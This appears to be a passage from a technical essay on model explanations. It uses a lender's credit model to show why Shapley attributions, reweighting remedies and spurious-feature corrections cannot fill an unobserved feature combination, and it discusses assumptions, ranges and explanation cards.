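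The lender needs data on only one combination, self-employed applicants with a missed payment. Suppose it makes 30 trial loans to such applicants and 22 default. The estimated log-odds of default are log(22/8) = +1.0, with a 95% interval from about +0.2 to +1.8. This interval excludes the additive model's +4 and the rival's −8, and narrowly excludes the two trees' predictions of +2 and 0.

The lender should choose these applicants at random from those it would normally refuse. If loan officers chose the ones who seemed safest, the trial would understate the risk for the rest. The trial also costs the lender money, because most of these borrowers will probably default.

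For images and text, an analyst can sometimes create the missing combination. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays, the patients' diagnoses stayed the same, so the researchers knew what the network should have predicted. The lender can also edit a record to create a self-employed borrower with a missed payment, but this borrower has no repayment history to compare with the model's prediction.

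### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty cell

Other remedies change how the model is trained. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on spurious features. They grouped the images by class and by whether the spurious feature was present.

Two of the methods change the influence of each group. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its error on the group where it currently does worst. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's final layer, using a smaller set of images with equal numbers from each group.

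Neither can work with an empty group. Reweighted training minimises

Σ (weight of group) × (average error in group),

but an empty group has no errors to average. If we give every self-employed borrower with a missed payment a weight of 1,000, the total doesn't change, because there are no such borrowers. The additive model, the two trees and the rival fit the three observed cells equally well whatever the weights are. A balanced subset fails for a similar reason, since the only way to match an empty group is to take nothing from the others.

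Groups can cause difficulties even when they aren't empty. Delzer and Bender found that a lack of images from their smallest groups in the validation data made choosing between models unreliable. Suppose one network is right on 80% of a rare group and another on 60%. With only five images from the group, the worse network would score at least as well as the better one 36% of the time.

Two further methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes this direction from every image's activations, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it. Both find the direction by comparing images with and without the feature within one class, so they can be used even if another class lacks the feature entirely. However, they rely on the direction being the same for both classes. P-ClArC will also discard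 useful information if this direction is not roughly perpendicular to those of useful features.

The lender could do something similar by treating every applicant as employed. A self-employed applicant with a missed payment would then get log-odds of +2. But the predicted default rate for self-employed borrowers *without* a missed payment would fall from 50% to 12%, when their actual rate in the loan data is 50%. Removing a feature helps only if the outcome doesn't depend on it.

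The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, is the only one that adds examples to the training set. It generates altered images, such as the same object without the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender found it the most consistently effective, but Bender helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. The other four methods need group labels, which this one doesn't. An automated tool that finds the groups by clustering similar attribution maps worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very unequal.

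Each altered or invented example still needs a correct label. A person can see that a picture of a dog still shows a dog after the watermark is removed, but no one can tell from an invented borrower's record whether that borrower would have repaid.

### Declaring an assumption

When the lender can't obtain the missing outcomes, it can use an assumption to limit what they might be. Additivity sets v to +4. Monotonicity, a weaker assumption, means that a feature never lowers the predicted risk, whatever the values of the other features. The next table gives employment's marginal Shapley value for two self-employed applicants under different assumptions.

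| Assumption | v | Applicant without a missed payment | Applicant with a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| A missed payment never lowers the risk | At least 0 | At least +0.67 | At least −0.67 |
| Neither a missed payment nor self-employment lowers the risk | At least +2 | At least +1.00 | At least +0.33 |
| As above, and together they add no more than they do separately | +2 to +4 | +1.00 to +1.33 | +0.33 to +1.33 |
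| The effects are additive | +4 | +1.33 | +1.33 |

For the applicant without a missed payment, assuming that missed payments never lower the risk is enough to make the attribution positive, and most people would accept that assumption. For the other applicant, the sign also depends on whether self-employment can lower the risk among people who have missed a payment. This is harder to judge, because self-employed people may miss payments for less serious reasons.

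Some training software can enforce monotonicity. The trained model will still give v a single value from the allowed range, so its attribution will look more precise than the assumption justifies. The lender should report the assumption with the attribution. It could also check whether missed payments have additive effects with other features, using those whose combinations with missed payments all appear in the data. If they do, additivity is more plausible here, but employment could still be an exception.

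### Reporting a range, or no attribution

The lender can give a finite range without any assumption if it splits the predicted probability instead of the log-odds, because a default rate must lie between 0% and 100%. For the self-employed applicant without a missed payment, employment's marginal Shapley value is 4.4 percentage points + q/6, where q is the default rate for the empty cell. This value lies between +4 and +21 points, so employment raises the applicant's predicted risk relative to the average whatever q is.

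However, the attribution's sign can depend on the scale. In log-odds, the same attribution is negative when v is below −4. A default rate just above zero has very large negative log-odds, so an extreme prediction for the empty cell can outweigh the predictions for the other cells.

For the self-employed applicant with a missed payment, the attribution to employment lies between −38 and +12 percentage points of probability. This range doesn't show whether employment counts for or against the applicant, so the lender should not report an attribution for employment unless it can defend a further assumption.

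The same calculation works with more features. The analyst replaces each prediction for an unsupported hybrid with 0% or 100%, whichever makes the attribution smallest, and then does the same for the largest. With many features, nearly every hybrid may be unsupported, and the range may be too wide to be useful. In that case, it is better to make a narrower claim that compares only observed combinations than to report a number for every feature.

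In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers of explanations include a card stating which conclusions each explanation supports. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refuses a loan, and the applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would change the decision. According to the card, higher savings would also change it, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the result. For SHAP, the paper recommends presenting several explanations so that users can see how stable they are.

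These statements describe the model's behaviour, so they could all be accurate for the lender's rival model. The lender would have to add information about its data. For a self-employed applicant with a missed payment, the card could read: "We have no repayment records for people in your situation. We cannot tell from our records whether being self-employed makes your risk higher or lower."
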